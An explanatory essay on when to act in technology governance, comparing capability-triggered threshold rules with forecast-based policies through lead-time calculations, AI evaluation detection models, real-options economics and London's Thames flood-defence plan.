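# Threshold Conditions and Forecasts as Guides to Technology Governance

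## Two ways to decide when to act on a technology

Technology governance is the laws, standards and company policies that limit how people build and use a technology. A large part of it is deciding when to act, because a safeguard that starts too early costs money and can hold back useful products, while one that starts after the harm has happened can't prevent it.

Suppose a government wants AI developers to guard their most powerful models against theft. The law could require this protection from 2030, or it could require it once a test shows that a model can give real help to someone attacking a power grid. Setting a date means guessing when dangerous models will arrive. If they arrive in 2028, the country goes two years without protection, and if they arrive in 2035, developers spend five years paying for protection that nobody needed yet. Tying the requirement to a test avoids both mistakes,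 provided that the test works and that developers can then install the protection fast enough.

The version with the test is a threshold rule, a policy that names a measurable condition in advance and ties a response to it. The version with the year is a forecast-based policy, whose timing or strength depends on a prediction of when or how far a technology will advance. These are also called the diagnostic and predictive approaches, respectively.

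The distinction predates AI policy. Lempert and Miro, in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, a training video on climate planning, describe a traditional "predict-then-act" model, in which planners predict future conditions and pick the policy that does best under them. Marchau and colleagues, in a 2019 textbook on the same subject, contrast this with a "monitor and adapt" model, in which planners watch events and change course as they learn.

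### The parts of a threshold rule

A threshold rule needs an indicator, which is the quantity people watch, and a trigger, which is the level of the indicator at which the response begins. It also needs the response itself and somebody whose job is to judge whether the indicator has reached the trigger.

Walker (2011), in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, gives the example of an airport that builds a new runway without knowing how far demand for flights will grow. Planners track demand (the indicator, which Walker calls a "signpost"). If demand rises past the level at which delays become unacceptable (the trigger), cargo flights or low-cost airlines move to nearby airports (the response). Drawing up this plan costs little. The airport may never use it, but a response will be ready if demand passes the trigger.

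People most easily forget to specify who judges whether a threshold has been crossed. Walker concedes that laws and regulations did not yet support some policies of this kind, such as policy changes triggered by outside events. The problem is harder in AI because the company that built a model usually holds the evidence about it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

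A threshold rule also needs a standard of proof. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) ask what information would be enough to show that an AI system has reached a threshold. They argue that regulators often wait for complete evidence, and that by then intervening may cost more or achieve less. They would let policymakers amend safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system do harm). Two rules with the same indicator and trigger can therefore take effect months apart if one regulator acts on a preliminary finding and the other waits for a full study.

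Planners often cannot measure the harm or capability that matters, so they watch a proxy, an indicator that is easier to measure. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* offers four criteria for choosing indicators: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Each indicator should bear on whether the policy is failing, and somebody should be able to observe it. The whole set should cover the ways things could go wrong but stay small enough for people to monitor. Relevance and observability tend to conflict in AI, where the easiest things to count are the least useful for judging danger.

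### Triggers that act and triggers that inform

Some triggers set off the response automatically. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are wary of such "trip wires". They observe that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that were expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance when they are reached. They prefer triggers that prompt planners to reassess their plans. For example, planners would have to revise any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

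The history they cite is poor evidence about how well a rule that tied a response to a threshold would have worked. Governments had generally not tied a response to an AI system passing a bar exam, so they had no reason to change policy when one did. The record shows what happens when milestones pass without such a rule. The point about disputed significance is harder to answer.

A condition can also serve purely to diagnose what stands in the way of a goal. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, works out how productive AI would have to become before public revenue from it could pay for a large transfer to the whole population. Nayebi describes the result as a diagnostic tool, not a prediction of when this will happen or a rule that mechanically determines policy. A government that falls short of the condition can check its components, such as the share of AI income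 it taxes or owns and the cost of running the systems, to find which one is holding it back.

John Howard makes a similar but looser argument in *Deep thinking needed on AI, not shallow predictions*, published in Pearls and Irritations. He argues that nobody knows whether AI will displace 40 per cent of jobs, but that policymakers can find out what determines whether it helps workers or replaces them, and that policy can influence such factors as skills, task design and bargaining power.

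### The parts of a forecast-based policy

A forecast-based policy consists of a prediction, a date or scale of effort based on that prediction, and a procedure for revising both.

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, break forecasting into three steps: define a question with clear criteria for settling it, collect numerical estimates, and check afterwards which estimate came closest. "AI will soon be dangerous" fails at the first step because it doesn't define "soon" or "dangerous". A usable prediction would specify the outcome and the date, such as "An AI model will pass this test before 2030."

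Using a forecast to choose a date for action also requires a value judgement. Suppose forecasters give a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous model arrives by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2032. Two governments could accept this forecast and still choose different dates. A government that fears the harm more than the expense will pick 2028, and one with the opposite priorities will pick 2032 or later.

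The revision procedure sets who reconsiders the date, how often, and on what evidence. This matters a great deal when forecasts change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert estimate for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. A law that based its date on the earlier survey would have needed revision almost immediately.

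Prediction can still be useful. In the early 1970s, Walker worked on a project for New York's fire department that used alarm records from 1967 to 1969 to predict, for each street alarm box in the Bronx, how likely an alarm was to mean a building fire. The prediction was under 0.5 per cent for one box and almost 32 per cent for another about three blocks away on the same street. In 1970 the two boxes produced about the same number of alarms, but the first had no building fires and the second had 25, 12 of them serious. The department could send fewer crews to the first box and keep them free for the second. As Walker says, this worked because the pattern of alarms stayed stable, and it would have failed if the pattern had shifted from year to year.

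Marchau and colleagues draw a similar boundary. Where planners understand the uncertainties well or have few options, predict-then-act does about as well as more elaborate methods and costs less. Either condition is rare for new technologies. Even a forecast of the right kind of event can miss what matters about it. Mengesha and colleagues recall that pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which defined COVID-19.

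### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast falls between the two approaches. It estimates what would follow if a stated condition held, without predicting when it will hold. An invented example is "If an AI model can do a month of engineering work unaided, there is a one in five chance of a major cyberattack within the following year." Such a forecast would help a government decide where to set a trigger.

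A forecast can also be conditional on a choice. Sarma and colleagues think that decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because they cannot learn from a bare probability whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking, for example, how the expected path of AI would shift under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. Dardaman and Gupta mention a related project in which Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, is arranging uncertainties about AI into "conditional trees" so that experts can find where they actually disagree.

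Every threshold rule that aims to prevent a harm depends on a conditional forecast, because whoever sets the threshold assumes that danger follows if the indicator goes much beyond it. These rules don't require predicting when the indicator will reach the threshold, which is a real advantage.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The classic statement of why timing is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, they don't know enough about the effects, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes a shorter version of the first half of this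 argument: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could still have changed its design, but nobody could have anticipated smog or leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but too much else depended on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on because it is still changing, and its effects show only as people turn it into products, deploy it widely and build it into economic and social life. Once established, it is hard to change because altering it means altering the other technologies that rely on it.

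Forecasting is meant to help people learn about a technology's effects sooner. A threshold rule is meant to keep control from becoming slow, because people settle the response while the technology is young and it starts when a specified condition is met. Threshold rules suit dangers that people can already describe but whose timing they can't predict, since someone has to know what to watch for. City officials in 1908 could not have written a smog trigger, because they had no idea that smog from cars was coming.

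Collingridge had little faith in prediction and recommended "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list further strategies from the same work, such as keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on any one of them. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. Deciding how much to spend on it requires predicting how bad the mistakes are likely to be. Croy concludes that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and hindsight, where people can make reliable predictions to some degree. That seems right, and it means that the choice between thresholds and forecasts depends on what people can predict in a given case.

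### The case for each approach

The main argument for thresholds is that people who disagree about timing can still agree on a response. An official who expects dangerous models in 2028 and one who expects them in 2045 won't agree on a date, but both can sign a rule that starts when a model passes a test. The second official gives up little by signing, since they expect the rule to have no effect for decades. Mengesha and colleagues credit AI companies' if-then commitments (promises to have stated protections in place if a model has a stated capability) with this advantage, because the commitments specify who acts and how without anyone needing to predict when.

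The disagreement may move from the date to the trigger. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) draws on experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which a group must invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When players do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies, cooperative investment collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. The parallel is imperfect because the uncertain threshold in those games is the point at which disaster strikes, whereas a trigger is a number that people choose and can specify exactly without knowing the danger point. An agreed trigger could even help if everyone accepts that it is on the safe side of that point.

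The main argument for forecasts is that some preparation takes years. Sarma and colleagues would start aid to displaced workers in response to observed effects such as job losses. But the programmes behind that aid, including retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, first need years of legislative and administrative work. A government that waits for layoffs before starting this work will not have the programmes ready when workers need them. Planners can calculate whether a given trigger leaves enough time, and where it does not, somebody has to act on a prediction.

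Kolt and colleagues add a reason to act early on dangers that spread, because the harm from delay multiplies while the burdens of early precautions often only add up. Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, describe the harms of acting on forecasts that turn out wrong. Premature rules can favour large firms that can afford compliance, and can discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost.

### What the main AI measures measure

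Threshold rules for AI mostly use one of three kinds of indicator.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. For the language models behind chatbots, a common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can make this estimate before training begins, earlier than any test of the finished model. But compute is a proxy for capability, and Sarma and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient.

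Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or plan a laboratory procedure. They come much closer to measuring the danger itself, but they require considerable skill and access to the model. A model's failure on a test also does not prove that it lacks the ability, because, as Dardaman and Gupta note, users can draw new abilities out of a model well after its release.

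The time horizon summarises many test results as a single length of time. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, not the model's, and a horizon for software tasks does not directly measure performance in nursing or law. Nayebi treats measures of this type as leading indicators, which can give early signs of economic change but cannot replace measurements of productivity.

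Any of these thresholds can become outdated as the technology changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and colleagues prepared at the state governor's request, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It asks lawmakers to include from the start a way to change the numbers and, if necessary, replace the metric.

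## When a threshold gives enough warning

A threshold rule gives enough warning when its lead time is at least as long as its response time. The lead time is the time between the indicator reaching the trigger and reaching the dangerous level. The response time is how long people need to notice that the indicator has reached the trigger, decide to act and put the response in place.

### Where the trigger must sit

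Suppose an indicator doubles every d months, the trigger is at level T and danger begins at level H. At t months after reaching the trigger, the indicator stands at T × 2^(t/d). It reaches H when 2^(t/d) equals H/T, which gives

lead time = d × log₂(H/T) months.

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the trigger and the danger. If H is eight times T, the indicator has to double three times, which takes 21 months at seven months per doubling.

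If the response takes L months, the lead time must be at least L. Solving for the trigger gives

T ≤ H × 2^(−L/d).

Mosca's inequality, which cryptographers use to decide when to start replacing encryption, rests on a similar comparison of times.

If a response takes 12 months and the indicator doubles every 7 months, the trigger can be no higher than about 30% of the dangerous level, because 2^(−12/7) is 0.30. If the indicator doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger can be no higher than about 10%. METR has reported both doubling times for AI time horizons, the shorter one more recently. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a doubling time of six months for training compute, which limits the trigger to 25% of the dangerous level.

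If a response takes 12 months, the trigger is the dangerous level divided by the annual growth factor. Kolt and colleagues report that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, so the trigger would be between a fifth and a quarter of the dangerous level.

The distance between T and H is the safety margin, and choosing it requires assuming a growth rate. Suppose a response takes 12 months to prepare, and a regulator who expects the indicator to double every 7 months sets the trigger at 30 per cent of the dangerous level. If the indicator actually doubles every 3.6 months, the lead time is about six months instead of twelve, and the indicator reaches about three times the dangerous level before the response is ready. If the regulator instead expects a 3.6-month doubling time and sets the trigger at 10 per cent, but the true doubling time is 7 months, the response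 is ready about 11 months early, at someone's expense.

A threshold rule still relies on a forecast, but a smaller one than a fixed date requires. Suppose a technology becomes dangerous at 100 times today's level, and the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.6 to 7 months. It would then become dangerous in 24 to 47 months, and a regulator who sets a date has to allow for that whole range. A regulator who sets the trigger at a tenth of the dangerous level only has to predict how long the last tenfold increase will take, which is 12 to 23 months.

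Errors about the danger level also affect how much warning people get. If harm begins at half the level people assumed, they lose exactly one doubling time of warning.

This assumes steady growth, but AI abilities do not always grow steadily. Kolt and colleagues explain that general measures of training performance improve smoothly as developers add computation, while specific abilities can appear suddenly. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent of the problems, and then OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 per cent. If a rule had set its trigger at 5 per cent and the danger level at 20 per cent, o3 would have passed both at once, leaving no lead time.

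Growth can also speed up between the trigger and the danger. In Gan's model, AI systems do AI research, so each gain in capability helps produce the next. With the same amount of computation, research runs ten times as fast at the end of the modelled period as at the start. A doubling time measured before the trigger would then be longer than the actual doubling time after it.

Regulators who distrust their estimate of the growth rate can lower the trigger or shorten the response. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, cutting the response from 12 months to 6 lets them raise the trigger from a tenth of the dangerous level to nearly a third.

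### What a late signal costs

A response that comes too late to prevent all the harm may still prevent some of it. Whether waiting for the signal was worthwhile then depends on the costs, as an invented example shows.

A government believes that a technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm that would cost 300. Safeguards costing 20 would prevent the harm completely. The government can act now, never act, or wait for a test result and act only on a warning. If harm is coming, the test gives a warning 80 per cent of the time (its sensitivity). If no harm is coming, it gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time.

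Never acting has an expected cost of 0.10 × 300, or 30. Acting now costs 20 whatever happens. For waiting, there are four possible outcomes:

- Harm is coming and the test gives a warning (8 per cent). The government pays 20 for safeguards.
- Harm is coming and the test misses it (2 per cent). The government suffers the full 300.
- No harm is coming but the test gives a warning (18 per cent). The government pays 20 for nothing.
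- No harm is coming and the test gives no warning (72 per cent). The government pays nothing.

The government therefore buys safeguards in 26 per cent of cases, at an expected cost of 5.2. Misses add an expected loss of 0.02 × 300, or 6, for a total of 11.2. If the warning comes so late that safeguards prevent only half the harm, the government also loses 150 in the 8 per cent of cases where the test correctly gives a warning. That adds 12 and brings the total to 23.2.

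| Policy | Expected cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Act now | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait for a timely signal | 5.2 | 6 | 11.2 |
| Wait for a late signal | 5.2 | 18 | 23.2 |

Compared with acting now, waiting saves 14.8 on safeguards and loses 6 through misses, a net saving of 8.8. Lateness costs 12, which is more than that saving, so acting now becomes the cheapest policy. Waiting would still be cheaper if the late safeguards prevented at least 63 per cent of the harm.

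In this example, 18 of every 26 warnings are false, but the government should still act on every one. Given a warning, the chance of harm is 31 per cent rather than 10, so the expected harm is about 92, far more than the 20 that safeguards cost. A high share of false alarms is a poor reason to discard a test when safeguards cost little compared with the harm.

The ranking also depends on the 10 per cent chance of harm, which is a forecast. With a timely signal, waiting is the cheapest policy if that chance is between about 2 and 22 per cent. With the late signal, the range shrinks to between about 4 and 8 per cent. The government therefore needs a more accurate estimate of the chance of harm to justify waiting when the signal comes later.

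The government could also prepare in advance. If spending 5 on preparation made the response fast enough to prevent all the harm, waiting would cost 16.2 in total, less than either acting now or waiting for the late signal without preparing. The government should be willing to spend up to 8.8 on this preparation.

The example assumes that safeguards cost the same later as now. If emergency safeguards cost more than about 54, acting now is better even when the signal is timely. The example also assumes that late safeguards are still half as effective as early ones, which may be optimistic for harms that spread, such as epidemics.

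### How long it takes to notice

The example treats the test's sensitivity as fixed and known. For AI, sensitivity depends on how thoroughly evaluators have tested at each level of danger. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically.

AI systems are placed on a single scale of danger, and the tests are ordered by the level each can detect. A test may miss a level that the system has reached, but it never detects one that the system has not reached. The evaluators estimate the system's level as the highest that any test has detected.

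A detection rate, r, describes how good the testing is at each level. If the system's true level is y_t, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some lower level y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

When the detection rate is a constant k, the chance of overlooking the danger is e^(−k(y_t − y)). This chance shrinks as the system moves further past y, and it shrinks faster when testing is better.

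In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one level per time step. The detection rate is four times higher in one scenario than in the other, and rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. When systems reach level 6, the chance that evaluators do not yet know systems have passed level 5 is 61 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher rate.

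Poor testing biases the estimate and delays evaluators in finding out that systems have passed the threshold. The paper calls the bias positive, but the estimate can never exceed the true level in this model, so the estimate understates the danger. With a constant detection rate, the bias, or average gap between the estimate and the true level, settles at about 1/k, which is half a level for the better tests and two levels for the worse ones. The delay, or monitoring lag, averages 0.5 steps with the better tests and 1.5 with the worse ones, excluding cases where evaluators never find out.

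Those figures apply only if testing is equally good along the whole scale. Bova and colleagues then let the detection rate fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had paid for tests of more serious dangers. This raised the chance of never detecting the crossing from just under 10 per cent to 40 per cent. When they also moved the threshold above level 6, that chance exceeded 80 per cent in both scenarios.

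Testing only for the most serious dangers lengthens the lag, because evaluators test too little just above the threshold. It also leaves them with a poor idea of how close systems are to the threshold before they cross it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level and tests for greater dangers.

They also expect competition to reduce testing. In their simulation, developers fund tests generously at first, then cut back as the rewards for speed grow. The early tests improve the estimate of danger for a while, but just past the threshold it falls far behind the actual danger. Accurate estimates in the early years are therefore weak evidence that evaluators will detect the threshold crossing that matters.

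The lag uses up part of the lead time. If one level on the danger scale corresponds to one doubling of the indicator, an average lag of 1.5 levels requires a trigger lower by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8. In the earlier case of a 7-month doubling time, if people need 12 months after they detect the crossing, the trigger falls from 30 per cent of the dangerous level to 11 per cent. With the better tests, it falls only to 22 per cent. A cautious planner would set it lower still, because these figures use average lags and many lags are longer.

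In the model, a signal also becomes more reliable the later it comes. The better tests reach 80 per cent sensitivity when systems are 0.8 levels past the threshold, but the worse tests reach it only at 3.2 levels. A government that insists on 80 per cent sensitivity may be choosing the late signal from the cost example without realising it.

The results depend on several strong assumptions. The model puts dangers on a single scale, but a real system may be good at hacking and poor at biology. It has no false positives, so it can't be used to estimate how often a threshold rule would lead to needless action. It also assumes that a test result still holds for later systems, and that evaluators can tell how good their tests are. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, and concluded that detection rates could not yet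 be worked out from these evaluations. The model is therefore better for comparing ways of testing than for predicting the lag of an actual testing programme.

### Learning by waiting and learning by scaling up

People also use time to find out whether a technology is dangerous at all, and economists disagree about whether holding it back helps people learn this.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that may later cause a disaster. Some sectors that switch will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best policy is then to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and in the others as confidence grows.

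One surprising result is that if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's capabilities, faster improvement eventually calls for slower adoption. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

The case for delay assumes that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024) examines what happens if learning depends on use. Some harms, such as the replacement of workers, are hard to assess until people use AI in real markets. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of that paper, explains that slowing AI down makes no sense in such cases if people can later withdraw it or fix the problems. If they can't, they run into Collingridge's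 dilemma, and the argument for speed is weaker.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down later. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. Scaling up and waiting both produce information, but scaling up risks locking in a dangerous technology and waiting delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, either because others bear part of the harm or because it keeps a large share of the gains.

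The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much risk the firm likes, so it looks for a rule that does best in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit is such a rule. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm can choose any scale up to the limit and pays no tax. The limit changes as new information arrives.

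The proof has two parts. First, if the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no rule can do better than the regulator making the decision itself, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. Second, if the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. A firm more willing to take risks than society would do this only when it is also good for society, so the firm's extra knowledge can't make society worse off.

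When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only rule that offers the same guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to abandon. The second property matters for any threshold rule, because a firm that expects the regulator to back down has little reason to prepare.

Like a threshold rule, the speed limit responds to evidence and doesn't require a date for danger. But to calculate the limit, the regulator has to estimate how much it will learn from waiting and how much from scaling up, which means forecasting the evidence rather than the technology.

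Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases where waiting also gives people time to make a bad technology safe, for example through safety research. The result still holds, and waiting becomes more valuable. Even so, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. That outcome supports the value of learning by scaling up, but it doesn't show that the risk was worth taking given what people knew in 2023.

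The proof fails if the firm is more cautious than society, perhaps for fear of lawsuits, because the firm might then hold back a technology that society would want. It also fails if the regulator has information that the firm lacks. Finally, it assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit, which is doubtful when a firm can move its work abroad or a foreign rival faces no limit.

### Commitments that people can't undo

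Real-options theory is the branch of economics that studies when to make a commitment that is costly to reverse. Its central idea is that being able to wait and learn more has value, and committing now gives up that value. A policy whose benefits only just exceed its costs may therefore be worth postponing.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Firms cannot recover the money they spend on cleaner equipment if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favours waiting, but pollution that stays in the environment keeps doing damage, which favours acting now.

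In Pindyck's worked example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years people will learn whether the annual damage from then on will be $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. Acting now has an expected net benefit of $0.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting ten years, and then acting only if the damage is high, raises the expected net benefit by $0.087 billion.

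Small changes to the example make acting now better than waiting. If the pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $0.162 billion. If it still decays at 2 per cent but the government can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years, acting now is better by $0.098 billion. A safeguard that people can remove cheaply should therefore have an earlier trigger than one they cannot remove.

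Greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting, even when it makes the worst outcome worse. If the two possible damage figures are $0 and $40 instead of $10 and $30, the advantage of waiting grows from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. The government will adopt the policy in the bad case whether or not it waits, but waiting lets it avoid spending $2 billion on a pollutant that turns out to be harmless.

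This result is easy to misapply to AI because Pindyck's policy takes effect as soon as the government adopts it, the damage builds up gradually over the ten years, and acting afterwards still stops further emissions. If the harm could happen all at once during the wait, or if the response took years, waiting would be much less attractive. Pindyck also acknowledges that treating policies as completely irreversible may be extreme. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) says that waiting on climate policy can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worthwhile when they learn slowly and tipping points may come soon. The same distinction applies to AI.

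There is often an option between committing and doing nothing. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at a firm that invests in AI, models a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a small pilot or wait. More uncertainty makes both the pilot and waiting more attractive relative to an irreversible commitment. The pilot is better than waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. In one illustrative case, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment minus 0.098. Competition reduces the value of waiting, because a company that waits may lose customers.

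A government could treat safeguards the same way. It could test a security standard with a few developers before any trigger is met, which would cost a fraction of the full standard and shorten its response time. By Tewari's reasoning, the trial is worth paying for only if its lessons still apply when the full standard is needed.

### When nobody knows the response time

The lead-time condition needs a figure for L, and sometimes the response is research that nobody has done yet. Gan studies this case in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

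A regulator in this model wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. The deadline limits how far development may fall behind its full-speed schedule, because a rival might overtake. Gan takes the figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are judgements rather than measurements.

Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times, since log₂(57) is 5.8. If all computing power goes into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline is 12 months after that, so the company has 30 months. On these figures, that is enough time for the safety research, although the company must also do its research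 on more capable models in the same period.

If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work takes about 34 months and the regulator can't keep both promises. It can keep both only if productivity is at least 57 per cent of the assumed figure. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so the regulator has to decide which promise to give up if it can't keep both. A risk ceiling limits the danger but allows the delay to grow. If the regulator instead fixes the share of computing power for each use, development follows a known schedule but the danger can vary.

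The 17-month figure also depends on the assumption that safety methods developed for today's models will still work on later, stronger ones. If the methods become less effective as models improve, the company has to redo some of the work, and the response takes longer.

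## Thames flood defences and central bank guidance

London's plan for its tidal defences depends on estimates of how long a barrier takes to design and build. Flood engineers can make such estimates, but nobody can yet do the same for AI safety research. The plan dates from 2012, so its thresholds have had time to work or fail. The US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England also tied interest rates to thresholds at about that time. The Federal Reserve dropped its unemployment threshold after 15 months, and the Bank of England did so after six.

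### London's flood plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, closes it when a storm or a very high tide would otherwise send water over the walls upstream. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects about 1.4 million people. The barrier opened in 1984, and its designers expected it to protect London until 2030.

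In 2002 the Agency began planning for the rest of the century. It didn't know how fast the water would rise, because scientists couldn't predict how ice sheets and Atlantic storms would respond to warming. The most likely rise in extreme water levels by 2100 was 90 centimetres, but the planners also tested their options against an unlikely rise of 4.2 metres, which scientists later cut to 2.7. Building for the larger rise might waste billions of pounds, but defences built for 90 centimetres would fail if it happened.

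The planners avoided this problem by starting with the defences instead of the climate, as Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* They worked out how large a rise in water level each part of the system could withstand. One threshold was the limit of the existing walls. Another was the level at which the barrier would no longer protect London from a storm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. If the water rose by 5 metres, protecting the city in its current form would become so difficult that people might have to leave some areas.

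They then grouped possible responses into packages. One package, which ends with an improved barrier, would cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. A rise of 4.2 metres would need a barrage, which closes off the river permanently. The packages begin with similar steps, such as raising walls, so the Agency could start work without choosing between them and could switch later.

For each response, the planners took the water level at which London would need it and subtracted the rise they expected during construction to get the level at which somebody has to decide. This is the same lead-time calculation as before, except that the sea rises by millimetres a year instead of doubling, so the safety margin is the yearly rise multiplied by the years of preparation. Suppose a new barrier takes 30 years from decision to operation. If the water rises 3.6 millimetres a year, as it has at the mouth of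 the estuary since 1990, the decision must come when the water is 11 centimetres below the level at which London needs the barrier. If it rises 10.5 millimetres a year, the average in the highest official projection, the margin is 31 centimetres. Under the projections of the time, planners would have to decide what to do about the Thames Barrier in about 2050.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. The Agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

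The trigger for raising the walls upstream is a limit on how often the barrier closes. Engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates, so the Agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year. As the sea rises, more ordinary high tides will require a closure. Higher walls upstream would let the Agency leave the gates open for more of these tides.

### What the reviews changed

The first review, in 2016, left the plan unchanged. The Environment Agency found that sea level had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than projected, but found no trend in storm surges or barrier closures.

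Trends can be hard to identify from closure figures. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reports that by 18 February the Agency had closed the barrier 43 times in 2013/14, compared with 35 times in the whole of the 1990s. But 38 of the 43 closures were a response to river flooding after heavy rain, and one wet winter is weak evidence about the average. The number also depends partly on the Agency's own choices, since the plan proposes that it stop using the barrier against river floods in west London by 2035. An indicator needs careful interpretation when the responsible body can change it by changing its own practice.

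The first full update came in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* give the new deadlines.

| Action | 2012 plan | After the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's upgrade or replacement | 2050 | 2040 |
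| Have that upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The Environment Agency brought the first upstream deadline forward by 15 years, citing accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models in its press release. Sea level had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911, and by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. But the monitoring review found that the recent rate was similar to the original plan's projection, so the measurements alone gave little reason to move the deadline that far.

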